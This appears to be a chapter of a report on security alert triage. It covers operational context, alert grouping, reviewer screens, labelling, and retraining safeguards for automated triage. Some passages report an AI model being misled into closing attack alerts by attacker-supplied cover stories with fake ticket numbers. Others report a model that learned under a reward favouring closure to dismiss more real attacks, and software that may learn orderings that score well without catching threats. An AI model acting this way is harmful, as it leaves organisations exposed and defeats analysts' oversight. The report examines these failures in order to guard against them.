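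## Keeping operational context in view

An alert shows that a rule matched, but judging the alert usually also requires operational context, meaning local facts about the machines, accounts and people involved. A reviewer of a closed alert needs these facts even more than a first-tier analyst does, because the reviewer has usually not followed the events that led up to it. Automatic dismissal also makes the facts harder to keep track of, because analysts learn many of them from the routine alerts that software now closes.

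### Local facts that change an alert's meaning

The role of a machine and the owner of an account show what activity to expect. A query that copies a whole customer table is routine for a database administrator and odd for someone in sales. Alahmadi and colleagues point out that when an alert reports an attack on Linux, it helps to know that the machine runs Windows.

Approved changes and scheduled maintenance explain much activity that would otherwise look like an attack. One analyst in the Oxford study described a surge of ICMP traffic, the type of network message the "ping" command sends. The networking team, which sat next to the SOC, could not explain it. The cause was a new security tool that the organisation had installed without telling the SOC.

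Normal behaviour differs between organisations. One analyst was misled when a customer's network went quiet on Fridays, because people there worked a different week. In another case, heavy traffic from a customer to another company looked suspicious until the SOC found out that the customer had just bought that company.

Earlier alerts and open incidents can make a weak signal important. Failed logins to an account matter more if someone then logs in to it from an unusual place, and an ordinary login matters more if a colleague is already investigating the account.

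Analysts know they need these facts but often struggle to get them. In the Oxford survey, 15 of 20 practitioners agreed that keeping up with network changes was difficult but necessary for diagnosing alerts. Companies that monitor other organisations' networks see only what their customers share. Some government customers classify their network diagrams, so some analysts never see them.

### A new service on ten servers

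A service is a program that runs in the background and often starts when the machine boots. Administrators install services to back up or monitor servers, and attackers install them to run malicious code on many machines at once. Suppose an alert at 02:10 reports the same new service on ten servers.

| Local fact | Suggests routine work | Suggests an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the servers | Ten web servers that the company updates together | Nine web servers and the payroll server |
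| Owner of the account | The server team | An employee in sales |
| Approved change | A ticket names the servers, program and account | No ticket, or a ticket for another program |
| Maintenance window | Tonight, 01:00 to 03:00 | Next week |
| Normal behaviour | The account installs software every month | The account has never installed a service |
| Earlier alerts | The same alert after last month's update, which the server team confirmed | Failed logins to the account at 01:40 |
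| Open incidents | None | A colleague is investigating the account owner's laptop |

A change ticket is the most useful of these facts if it matches closely. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 such alerts come from attacks and that 90% of the legitimate installations have a ticket. If the software accepts any ticket for those servers that night, one of the ten attacks might coincide with a ticket by chance. Then one of the 892 alerts with a ticket would come from an attack (0.11%), compared with nine of the 108 without a ticket (8%).

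The ticket makes an attack much less likely, but the 0.11% probability is still more than five times the 0.02% closing threshold from the earlier cost example. Suppose the software also checks the exact list of servers, the account, and the program's hash (a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents). If only one attack in 1,000 would pass all these checks, the share of attacks among the matching alerts falls to about 0.001%, and the software can reasonably close them.

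The software has to look up the ticket in the change system, because an attacker may have supplied the ticket number. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the cover stories that persuaded a model to close attack alerts included a ticket number in a field the attacker controlled. Even when the ticket is real, the approved program may itself be compromised, as the 3CX update was.

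Even without a ticket, more than nine in ten of these alerts would be legitimate under the same assumptions, so the analyst should phone the server team before isolating ten working servers. If nobody answers, suspending the account that installed the service would usually cause less disruption than isolating the servers.

### How analysts look for context

*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) recorded five junior analysts thinking aloud as they worked in a commercial SOC. The researchers took 178 harmless alerts from the SOC's normal work and produced another 22 by replaying ten attacks. Two analysts investigated each alert, for a total of 400 investigations.

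The analysts looked at information about the affected machine in 97% of investigations. They sought evidence about the attacker in 58%, checked what the detection rule was for in 53% and looked for related alerts in 48%. They searched for how often the same alert had fired before in only one of the 400 investigations. In 22%, they recalled related alerts from memory, with remarks such as "We have another SSH brute force, which happens quite often".

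Analysts also stopped early when they found a familiar sign of failure. In 24 investigations of harmless alerts, the analyst cited a "404" response, which means the web page does not exist, as a direct reason for dismissal. This shortcut is sensible for a single failed request, but a 404 response does not show whether the same attacker succeeded elsewhere.

The researchers then built a panel into the SIEM with a tab for each of the four kinds of information. The panel fills in simple facts automatically and runs prepared searches, such as one for earlier alerts of the same type. About a year later, four other junior analysts used it on 18 of the original alerts.

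| Information gathered | Attack alerts, no panel | Attack alerts, panel | Harmless alerts, no panel | Harmless alerts, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the rule | 80% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Related alerts | 50% | 100% | 48% | 75% |
| The affected machine | 98% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Evidence about the attacker | 89% | 100% | 54% | 69% |

The increase in searches for related alerts came mainly from analysts checking the alert's history. With the panel, analysts also needed a median of 5.5 steps to investigate an attack alert instead of 8. The panel saved no steps for harmless alerts, and some simple cases took longer because analysts kept looking after they had enough evidence to close them.

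These results are encouraging for a simple tool, but they rest on only 36 investigations with the panel, and the analysts knew they were supposed to use it. The comparison measures what they looked at and how many steps they took, not whether they reached the right verdict. Earlier work by Kersten's group gives some reason to expect better verdicts. When junior analysts followed the same order of investigation, their odds of a correct verdict rose by 167%. For analysts who had been right 60% of the time, that would mean being right about 80% of the time.

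### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An analyst can judge an alert correctly without understanding it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

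The 12 participants were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but only 39% of their explanations for correct decisions identified the real cause. All 12 recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight explained it correctly, using the scanner's identity and the asset database. Eleven recognised a false alarm caused by developers' normal work, but only one could explain it, because the explanation depended on a firewall rule written for those developers.

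The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, since four of the six cases were false alarms and an analyst who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%. The figure is also slightly uncertain, because the results count a case about Windows connectivity checks as a false alarm, while a footnote lists it as a true one. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score falls to 75%.

Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the asset database. They spent about five minutes on each case and did not find it. The three best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the asset database. One of the weakest performers finished in 18 minutes, felt confident, and gave "action was prevented, it is OK" as the reason for closing a case.

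Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have understood a case but described it badly. The study also covers only one SOC. Still, it suggests that giving analysts access to context is not enough. The researchers recommend putting asset details, known business processes and recent changes directly into the alert, though they did not test this.

### When the context is missing

In Canale's simulation, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite kept about 22 of 73 attacks (30%) in the analysts' queue when it had the tables that link people to their devices and roles, and about 15 (21%) without them. The number of false alerts stayed the same, so the model did not become more cautious without the tables. A difference of seven attacks in one simulated period is only a rough measure of the effect of removing context.

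Removing the device inventory from the earlier detection stage barely changed the share of attacks detected, but it raised false alerts by 64%, from 31 to 51 a day. Without the inventory, the software treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated, so each had half the evidence and both could raise an alert. The median investigation time in Prophet's survey was 45 minutes. At that rate, the 20 extra alerts would take analysts 15 hours a day.

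Some tables were more valuable than others. Removing the on-call schedule added nine false alerts a day to one set of rules, because nothing else explained work at night, but removing the list of approved software builds made no measurable difference, because other logs recorded the same problems. A SOC could run a similar test on its past alerts to find out which sources its software depends on.

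Knowing what is normal at a given hour also helped. Canale added rules that flag unusually large data transfers. Comparing each hour with the same hour on other days caught 29 of 39 attacks that the system had missed and added no false alerts. Comparing each hour with all hours caught 24 and added ten false alerts, all from nightly backups, which also made some real attacks look normal. Canale wrote these rules after seeing which attacks had escaped, so the result does not show how well they would catch other kinds of attack.

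### Grouping related alerts

Software can gather some of this context by grouping alerts that seem to belong together. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues, 2025) represents alerts as points in a graph. For each username and internet address in a new alert, the software draws a link to the most recent alert with the same username or address. It then removes any link between alerts that are more than a set time apart, and the alerts that remain connected form a group.

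Suppose one alert reports failed logins to Maria's account. Ten seconds later, a second reports a successful login to the account from a new address, and two seconds after that, a third reports a scan from that address. The first and second alerts share a username, and the second and third share an address. If alerts are grouped when they share a username within 30 seconds or an address within three seconds, all three form one group, even though the first and third share neither.

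The researchers tested the method on 2.7 million alerts from simulated attacks on a small company. On average, 82% of the alerts in a group came from the same step of an attack, compared with 30% when the software grouped alerts by time alone. Most of the difference came from one type of attack, smuggling data out through DNS, the system that looks up internet names. Without it, the figures were 99.9% and 95.7%.

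This measure, called purity, does not measure whether a group is complete. If the software put every alert in its own group, purity would be 100% and analysts would gain nothing. Eckhoff and colleagues also chose different time limits for different types of attack, but a SOC could not do this before it knew which type it was facing.

In Canale's simulation, links between people, devices and services were most useful when an attack crossed several systems. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, the links raised the share of such attacks detected from 62% to 81%, compared with an increase from 63% to 66% for attacks visible in only one part of the company's systems. But analysts had to open more case files per attack.

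Grouping can also hide attacks. A proxy server that carries everyone's web traffic would link hundreds of unrelated alerts, and an analyst who recognised the first few as harmless might close them all. Eckhoff and colleagues suggest excluding addresses like the proxy's, and Canale stops risk from spreading through anything with more than 150 connections. Either measure also removes real links when an attacker uses the proxy.

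If an attacker waits a minute between steps, a three-second time limit for grouping alerts puts each step in a different group. A SOC could keep short limits for its queue but let reviewers extend them when they open a case.

The greatest danger is applying one verdict to a whole group, as one of the models at Sandia did. If the ten new services form a group, the screen should show that one of the servers runs payroll. Software should not close the whole group just because the other nine match a ticket.

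Eckhoff and colleagues also trained a model to match new groups with past incidents, so that analysts could see how others had handled similar cases. The model ranked related groups as closer on average, but each test included only two groups from the attack in question, which is far too few to show that a SOC could rely on the matches.

### What a reviewer should see

The panel that Kersten and colleagues tested was for open alerts. Someone reviewing a closed alert also needs a way to check the software's investigation. The design below is a reasonable proposal for that, but it has not been tested.

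The screen should start with the raw events. For the ten servers, these are the records of each installation, with the account, file name and hash. The screen should also link to the full logs, because a selection of events can leave out the attack, as it did for a few alerts in Canale's test.

A timeline should then show these events alongside others involving the same servers and account. For example, it might show a login from an unfamiliar laptop at 01:52, the ten installations, and a connection to an unknown address at 02:20. It should also include approved changes and alerts that the software closed.

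The reviewer also needs a list of the sources the software searched, with the exact search terms, the period covered and the result. These details help the reviewer notice a search that was too narrow and avoid mistaking an empty result for evidence of safety. The list should mark any source that was missing or out of date, such as a server that stopped sending logs at midnight or an asset inventory that nobody had updated for 40 days. An outdated inventory can be worse than a missing one, because it may still list an address as the company's scanner after the scanner is gone.

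The strongest evidence for and against an attack should follow, with each claim linked to the event that supports it. In this case the ticket covers nine of the servers but not the payroll server. Two or three points on each side are probably enough. One of the cases in Moosmann's study involved more than 31,000 logged events, and participants were unsure which mattered.

In an audit, the reviewer's independence matters, so the software should hide its verdict and explanation until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. It should also give both lists of evidence equal space, since a longer list on one side would suggest the verdict. In an urgent escalation, the analyst should see everything immediately.

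### What analysts no longer see

When software closes routine alerts, analysts lose a source of knowledge that no database contains. The analysts in Kersten's study often recognised harmless activity because they had seen it before. In 20% of investigations of attack alerts, they also recalled something about the attacker, such as an address they had already found to be malicious. An analyst who sees only escalated alerts has fewer chances to build such memories and may find it harder to tell when routine activity has changed. This inference is plausible, but Kersten and colleagues did not follow analysts before and after automation.

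Tim Leehealey, an executive at the security vendor Strike48, argues without giving data that AI agents can assemble the context so that analysts can focus on judging it. Tests of Kersten's panel support part of this idea, since prepared searches led analysts to look at more information. But analysts who never have to find the information themselves may get worse at noticing when the agent has left something out.

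Dismissing alerts can also separate weak signals that would matter together. In one test, Canale gave a person or machine three faint anomalies, none convincing alone. Software that added up the evidence detected 70% of these cases. It would have had no evidence to combine if a triage program had closed each anomaly separately and deleted it from the record.

Closing an alert should remove it from the queue but keep it available as evidence, so that detection rules and investigators can still use it when another alert involves the same account or machine.

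### Searchable closures and automatic reopening

Every closure should leave a record that analysts can search by account, machine, address, file and detection rule. The record should contain the reason for the closure and the facts it relied on. Kersten's panel provides some support for this, because analysts checked an alert's history much more often when they had a prepared search for it.

A count of earlier alerts can mislead, however. One analyst who used the panel found that an alert had fired 142 times before. That might mean people had investigated it many times and found it harmless, or software had closed it 142 times for the same bad reason. The record should show how many of the closures a person checked.

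These studies did not test the proposal to reopen closed alerts automatically. In the simplest version, an alert returns to the queue when a fact behind its closure turns out to be wrong. If the software closed the ten-server alert because of a change ticket and the server team later reports that it postponed the work, the alert should reopen immediately. It should also reopen when missing logs arrive and contradict the verdict, when investigators confirm an attack on one of the servers, or when a security company identifies the installed file as malicious.

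Rules for reopening alerts need limits. If software closes 9,000 alerts a day and the SOC can reopen any from the past 30 days, 270,000 alerts are eligible. A rule that reopened every alert involving a busy proxy server could return thousands at once. The SOC should group reopened alerts into one investigation and review those about important machines first.

Alerts should also be reopened because of specific new facts, not a general suspicion that lasts for weeks. When Canale made risk scores fade more slowly, with a half-life of 24 hours instead of one hour, false alerts rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. Keeping old evidence searchable avoids this increase, because the evidence does not raise an alert until something new connects to it.

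### Shift handover and practice

At the end of a shift, the next team needs to know what is still uncertain. In Moosmann's study, only 22 of 72 decisions were correct and came with a valid explanation. For their explanation, some analysts just copied the alert's name or the SIEM's output. A colleague who took over such a case would have had to investigate it again.

A useful handover note for the ten servers might record that the ticket covers nine of them, that the payroll server's owner did not answer at 02:40, and that one server has sent no logs since midnight. It should state who will call the owner again and when. It should also cover automatically closed alerts involving machines under investigation, since the next shift would not otherwise see them. Moosmann and colleagues mention handovers as a reason explanations matter, but they did not test a handover procedure.

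Practicing on closed alerts could help analysts keep their skills and knowledge of routine activity. The SOC could give each analyst six closed alerts a week, without the verdicts, and ask for a decision and a reason. At the pace of Moosmann's exercise, this would take each analyst half an hour a week, or five hours in total for a team of ten. A senior analyst would then go through the evidence with them. The set should include ordinary harmless alerts as well as known mistakes, because beginners need to learn what normal activity looks like.

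Moosmann and colleagues recommend regular exercises in explaining decisions, and some participants said they had learned from taking part. The study did not retest participants, so it does not show whether practice improves their work. A SOC could find out by repeating the exercise every few months with new cases of similar difficulty and comparing decisions and explanations across rounds.

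## How analysts' decisions change later prioritisation

The verdicts analysts record also affect how software treats later alerts. The software can apply one verdict, right or wrong, to thousands of alerts. A SOC therefore needs to know how its software uses each verdict and which alerts never received a verdict.

### From a verdict to a changed rule, threshold or model

Suppose a program triggers an alert by reading 40,000 files on a server in an hour. An analyst finds that the program was the nightly backup and closes the alert as benign.

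The quickest way to use this verdict is to write a suppression rule that drops the same alert for the same server. Such rules save a lot of work. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale simulated a set of detection rules that raised 4,310 false alerts a day. Over 12 hours, the software then learned which rules fired on which people and machines during harmless activity, and suppressed those combinations. False alerts fell to 62 a day, but the share of attacks detected also fell, from 69% to 60%.

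Analysts' verdicts can also change the threshold below which the software closes alerts. Suppose a SOC has 200 past attack alerts and sets the threshold so that no more than 2% of them, or four, score below it. If analysts had mislabelled the three lowest-scoring of these as benign, the SOC would count only 197 attack alerts. It could then raise the threshold until three of those 197 scored below it, a measured rate of 1.5%. The software would close those three as well as the three mislabelled alerts, which is six of the 200, or 3%.

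Retraining a model usually takes longer, but it can extend a verdict to alerts that only resemble the original. Some methods do this deliberately. Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, which groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can label a whole group at once. It cut their workload by about 90%, but each mistaken label affects every alert in the group.

In another method, analysts choose which of several orderings of the queue they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the prioritisation software trains on its predictions. Ndichu and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this approach, including that analysts disagree with each other and that the software may learn to produce orderings that score well without catching more attacks.

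All these methods depend on getting enough verdicts soon enough. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) cites a survey of alert prioritisation by the L2DHF team, which identified sparse labels and delayed feedback as central challenges. If investigators confirm an attack three weeks after software closed the alert, any model trained in the meantime had either the wrong label for that alert or no label.

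### Why "benign" is not enough

Analysts may use "benign" to mean that the activity was legitimate, that an attack failed, or that nobody needs to do anything. Rapid7's 2021 blog post *Talkin' SMAC* uses a hypothetical example to show the harm this can do. A Word document starts PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. Stray characters and odd capitals disguise the command, which is meant to download and run a file. The analyst then finds that the download address was "sinkholed", meaning a defender had redirected it to a harmless server.

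An analyst may mark an alert about a disguised PowerShell attack as benign because the attack failed and the customer doesn't need an urgent warning. If other analysts do the same for a year and the SOC then trains a model on their labels, the model will miss disguised PowerShell attacks because its training data labels so many of them benign. To correct the labels, analysts would have to investigate a year's alerts again.

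Reporting software can corrupt labels too. In Rapid7's second example, marking an alert malicious automatically sends the customer a report. Some customers ask not to receive reports about unwanted but minor programs, so analysts start marking those alerts benign. A model trained on these labels misses such programs for customers who do want to know about them.

Rapid7 recommends recording four separate labels. Status describes the progress of the case, malice the nature of the activity, action the response needed, and context any other useful information. The table applies these labels to three alerts.

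| Alert | Status | Malice | Action | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised PowerShell, download redirected | Closed | Malicious | Sinkholed | Common malware |
| Hired tester scans the network | Closed | Malicious | Ignore | Authorised test |
| Nightly backup reads 40,000 files | Closed | Benign | Ignore | Backup |

The second row shows how much definitions vary. At NCSA, Yang and colleagues counted alerts caused by hired testers as benign triggers. Rapid7 would label them malicious, because the activity imitates an attack and a model should learn to recognise it.

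Even with separate labels, developers must choose which one to train a triage model on. A model trained on the malice label will send analysts many attacks that other defences have already stopped. Training on the action label may repeat the PowerShell mistake, and is safe only if the model also receives the fact that made the alert harmless, in this case the redirected address. The model can then learn to close disguised PowerShell alerts when something has blocked the download, and to escalate them otherwise.

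Chen and colleagues, who developed REFINE at the Chinese technology company Baidu, describe a similar case. Alerts about an address that once required escalation can become safe to dismiss after the company blocks the address at the edge of its network. Because REFINE learns from analysts' decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts, it has to check that the block is still in place.

Rapid7 wants analysts to choose between "malicious" and "benign" before they can continue, and warns that they will misuse a third option such as "suspicious". That risk is real, but forcing a choice when logs are missing also produces bad labels. A SOC could keep only those two options and let analysts leave the field blank if they set the alert's status to "could not determine". The SOC could then leave the alert out of the training data instead of counting it as benign.

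The four labels also leave out who gave the verdict. A SOC that closes alerts automatically needs to record whether each verdict came from a person or from software and, if from a person, whether they had already seen the software's verdict.

### Alerts without a verdict

Suppose ten alerts of one attack type arrive, and all ten come from real attacks. The software closes eight and sends two to analysts, who recognise both as attacks. If the SOC stores the eight closures as benign, only 20% of these alerts are labelled as attacks. The next model learns from those labels that the type is usually safe and may close nine of the next ten. The model after that would learn from records in which only 10% are labelled as attacks.

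*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the general problem that earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. For example, a court cannot observe what the people it detained before trial would have done if released.

The SOC should first mark the eight closures "unreviewed", so that the model does not treat them as benign. It also needs people to review a random share of the closures, as in the audits described earlier, because the remaining labels come only from alerts that the software had already rated suspicious.

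It then weights each reviewed alert by the inverse of its probability of being reviewed. If the SOC reviews a quarter of closures at random, it will review two of the eight on average. Each stands for four closures, so it gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4. The two alerts that the software escalated were certain to be reviewed, so each has a weight of 1. The estimated number of attacks is 2 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 10, which is correct.

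A larger example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose 1,000 alerts of one type arrive in a month. The software escalates 200, and analysts find 40 attacks among them. It closes the other 800. Analysts review a random 80 of those and find two attacks.

| Treatment of the 800 closures | Share of attacks in the training data | Estimated false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Store all as benign | 4% | 0% |
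| Leave all out | 20% | Unknown |
| Include the 80 reviewed closures with a weight of 1 | 15% | 5% |
| Include the 80 reviewed closures with a weight of 10 | 6% | 33% |

Only the last row estimates both figures properly. The two attacks found in 80 reviewed closures represent about 20 among all closures, so the software missed an estimated 20 of 60 attack alerts, a false-negative rate of about 33%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two attacks, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 64%. But a SOC that stored every closure as benign would have concluded that its software missed no attacks.

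During training, the weights multiply the penalty for each mistake. The penalty for misclassifying one of the 80 reviewed closures is ten times that for misclassifying an escalated alert, because each reviewed closure represents ten alerts.

Oliver and Batta made a related correction for Carbon Filter. Analysts had given feedback mainly on suspicious alerts, so malicious ones were overrepresented. The researchers copied alerts in the training data in proportion to how often they occurred in practice, which has much the same effect as weighting. This reduced the share of malicious alerts from 1.4% to 0.15% in one team's feedback and from 3.1% to 1.2% in another's. Copying cannot add verdicts for kinds of alerts that nobody reviewed.

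Weighting has the same limit. If a SOC never reviews closures of a certain type, their selection probability is zero and no weight can represent them. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail when earlier decisions determine which labels exist. They suggest filling some of the gaps with cases in which experts consistently make the same decision. In a SOC, this would be reasonable only for decisions that people made independently, because software that closes the same type of alert every time is also consistent, whether or not the closures are right.

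Very small selection probabilities also make the estimated miss rate unstable. If the SOC reviews one closure in 1,000, each attack found in the sample counts as 1,000, so the estimate jumps whenever reviewers find one. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes software that checks the quality of content, not security alerts, caps the largest inverse-probability weights to make the estimate steadier. But with a cap of 100, each attack would count as 100 instead of 1,000, and the estimated miss rate would be too low. Reviewing more closures is safer than relying on very large weights.

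The SOC must also record each closure's selection probability when it draws the sample, because it can't reconstruct the weights later without that record. If it reviews 10% of ordinary closures in March and 2% in April, each reviewed closure has a weight of 10 in March and 50 in April. The same weights apply to reviewers' mistakes, so if a reviewer misses an attack in the April sample, it counts as 50 benign alerts in the training data.

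### What an update can lose

A model that learns from new verdicts can catch more attacks overall but start missing some it used to catch. Ndichu and Ozawa (2026) measured this in *STRAL* using recorded streams of alerts. They trained a classifier on older alerts, then kept one copy unchanged and updated another whenever the pattern of that copy's scores shifted. At each shift, the system requested labels for up to 50 recent alerts and trained the copy further on them.

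On one set of network alerts, the unchanged classifier caught about 5,800 of 16,077 important alerts, or 36%. The updated one caught about 6,480, or 40%. It caught 3,000 alerts that the unchanged classifier had missed, but it missed about 2,330 that the unchanged classifier had caught, or two-fifths of the earlier detections. A SOC that looked only at the overall detection rate would not have known about this loss. False alerts also rose to two and a half times their previous number.

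Each update used only the latest batch of labels, which may be one reason the classifier lost earlier detections. Half of the alerts chosen for labelling had the scores closest to the threshold, and the other half had the highest scores. These alerts are useful for adjusting the threshold, but an attack alert with a very low score would hardly ever get a label. The random review of closed alerts would cover this gap.

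Ndichu and Ozawa also tested a safeguard called Guard. Before an update took effect, Guard compared the old and new classifiers on alerts with known labels and rejected the update if the new classifier caught a smaller share of important alerts or raised more false alerts. On the same network alerts, the system with Guard made the same decisions as the unchanged classifier. It still requested 3,550 labels, which would cost $35,500 at $10 each.

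When tested on Wazuh alerts, Guard allowed some updates to the classifier. False alerts fell from 522 to 471, but the classifier missed two attack alerts it had previously detected. Guard compares only totals, so it can accept an update that misses ten attacks the classifier used to catch if it also catches ten new ones. The test was also less independent because some of the test alerts were used to train the original classifier. Before accepting an update, a SOC should list the individual attack alerts that the update would newly miss and have someone review them.

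These were replays of recorded alerts, and the system received the correct label immediately after each request. The updates might work less well with real analysts, who answer late and make mistakes. An alert could also be labelled "important" without anyone having verified an attack.

### A reward that favours closing

Even perfect labels can produce a worse model if training rewards the wrong behaviour. In Canale's training experiment, described earlier, Qwen3-4B closed 36% of unfamiliar attack alerts before reinforcement learning and between 43% and 86% after it, across six runs. A second pass through the labelled examples instead lowered the share to 13%. Reinforcement learning may have raised it because the reward favoured closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack.

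That threshold depends on the penalty for closing an attack. With the other rewards unchanged, suppose the model loses *K* points for each attack alert it closes. If *p* is the probability of an attack, closing an alert earns on average

(1 − *p*) − *Kp*,

and review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore pays when 1 − *p* − *Kp* > 0.5*p*, or

*p* < 1 / (*K* + 1.5).

Raising *K* from 1 to 5, as Canale did in two runs, lowers the threshold from 40% to about 15%. *K* would have to be about 5,000 to reach the 0.02% threshold from the earlier cost example.

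Raising *K* that far might not help, because the training method rescales the rewards. The model judges each alert eight times, and the method subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each one, then divides the result by their spread. Suppose the model sends an attack alert to review seven times and closes it once. With *K* = 1, the closure scores −2.47. With *K* = 5, the difference from the average and the spread grow by the same factor, so the closure still scores −2.47. The higher penalty has an effect only when the eight answers receive at least three different rewards.

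This may explain why the fivefold penalty reduced wrong closures in one run and not in the other. Canale suggests that a proper test would change which outcome the reward favours rather than the size of the penalty. For example, the reward could favour review over closure for any alert that lacks clear evidence of harmless activity.

The 0.4 threshold remains a hypothesis because the model always stated a confidence of 0.9, which does not show what probability of attack it assigned to each alert. In each run, the model could also learn from only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers, because the rest contained no differences in reward.

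Much of the increase came from the 56 alerts about misused emergency access. The model closed 25 of them after one pass through the labelled examples and 10 after two. After reinforcement learning with the original penalty, it closed between 41 and 55. Other attack types might have given a different result.

Canale recommends ordinary training on labelled examples, with the number of passes chosen on separate validation data. He also recommends testing on unfamiliar attack types over several training runs. Results ranged from 43% to 86% across runs, so a SOC that did only one run and happened to get 43% would badly underestimate the risk.

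### Changes that people can check and undo

Ndichu and colleagues found that SOCs still lack a formal, auditable way to feed analysts' verdicts back into detection rules. They warn of "suppression drift", in which software gradually drops more alerts than anyone intended, and of blind spots that attackers could control. For example, an attacker might log in from an unfamiliar machine every night for a month and do nothing else. Once analysts had closed enough of the resulting alerts and someone had written a rule to suppress them, the attacker could begin the real attack.

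The procedure below addresses these risks. It combines measures that researchers have mostly tested separately or not at all, so a SOC should treat it as a starting point.

Every suppression rule should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. A rule for a nightly backup, for example, should name the program, account, server and hours, and might last 90 days. After that, the alerts return to the queue unless someone renews the rule. If the server's role changes sooner, the rule should end immediately.

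A SOC with 400 such rules would have to renew four or five a day, which takes about 45 minutes at ten minutes each. People may start renewing rules without reviewing them, so the renewal screen should show how many alerts the rule has suppressed and a random sample of them. The SOC can do this only if it keeps a copy of the alerts it suppresses.

Before a new model or rule goes live, the SOC should test it on attack types that its developers did not use. Canale's pipeline, described earlier, caught far fewer of the attack types that he wrote after he had tuned its rules. To test a trained model, the SOC can remove one attack type from the training data, train the model on the rest, count how many alerts of the removed type it closes, and repeat this for each type.

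The SOC should also keep a permanent collection of old attacks in its test set, even when they no longer belong in the training data. REFINE uses only recent cases when it revises its instructions for judging alerts, because older ones may reflect outdated priorities. That helps it follow changes in the business, but it could also lose the only examples of a rare attack.

Canale turned his simulation into a test that could run every night and before each change. The test fails if any result is more than three standard deviations worse than its average over ten earlier simulated periods. This catches large failures, but the limit is loose. One detection method caught 76% of attacks on average. If its standard deviation was four percentage points, that rate could fall to 64% without failing the test. The SOC should also have a stricter rule for attacks that the previous version caught.

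The new version should then have a trial run, in which it classifies live alerts for a while but cannot close any. The old version still controls which alerts are closed, and analysts should not see the new version's results. Suppose the old version sends analysts 1,000 alerts a day and the new one would have closed 200 of those. Analysts review all 200 anyway, so the SOC learns without any extra reviews whether closing them would have been safe.

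A week is too short for this. By the earlier calculation, the SOC needs about 15,000 additional closures without an attack to support a threshold of 0.02%. At 200 a day, that takes 75 days. A shorter trial can still reveal serious faults, but the SOC should then limit the new version to low-risk alerts.

Any change that lets software close more alerts, including a change to the threshold, should require a person's approval. The request should include the test results and the number of additional alerts the software would close. Suppose a higher threshold would close 300 more alerts a day, and one in 1,000 of those belongs to an attack. The SOC would save $3,000 a day at $10 a review but lose an average of $15,000 a day at $50,000 for each missed attack, so it should reject the change.

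The person who approves the change should have responsibilities beyond shortening the queue, and should check where the supporting verdicts came from. According to Soldatov, Kaspersky reviews analysts' verdicts before using them for training, and the same check makes sense before moving a threshold. A change that sends more alerts to people should not need prior approval, so that an analyst who notices a problem at night can act immediately.

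The SOC should keep the previous model, along with its threshold, instructions and suppression rules, so that it can restore them all at once. It should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as one confirmed wrong closure on a critical server. In REFINE, a single missed threat among the sampled closures starts a new round of revision.

Restoring the old model does not reopen the alerts that the faulty one closed. The SOC should rerun the old model on those alerts and reopen any it escalates. It should also mark the faulty model's closures as unreviewed so that the next model isn't trained on them. In a system like Sophos's AACT, which uses investigation rates from the past 30 days, mistaken verdicts could keep lowering scores for a month after the rollback unless someone recalculated the rates.

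Retraining gives the SOC another reason to keep reviewing a random sample of closed alerts, even after many reviews have found no mistakes. These reviews are the only regular source of labels for alerts that the software confidently closes, and the weighting doesn't work without them.

Reducing the audits too far has nearly the same effect. Suppose the software closes 800 alerts of one type each month, and a new attack starts causing 1% of them. If people review 10% of the closures, there is a 91% chance that they will see at least one of the attack alerts within three months. If they review only 1%, there is a 38% chance that they will see none in a year.
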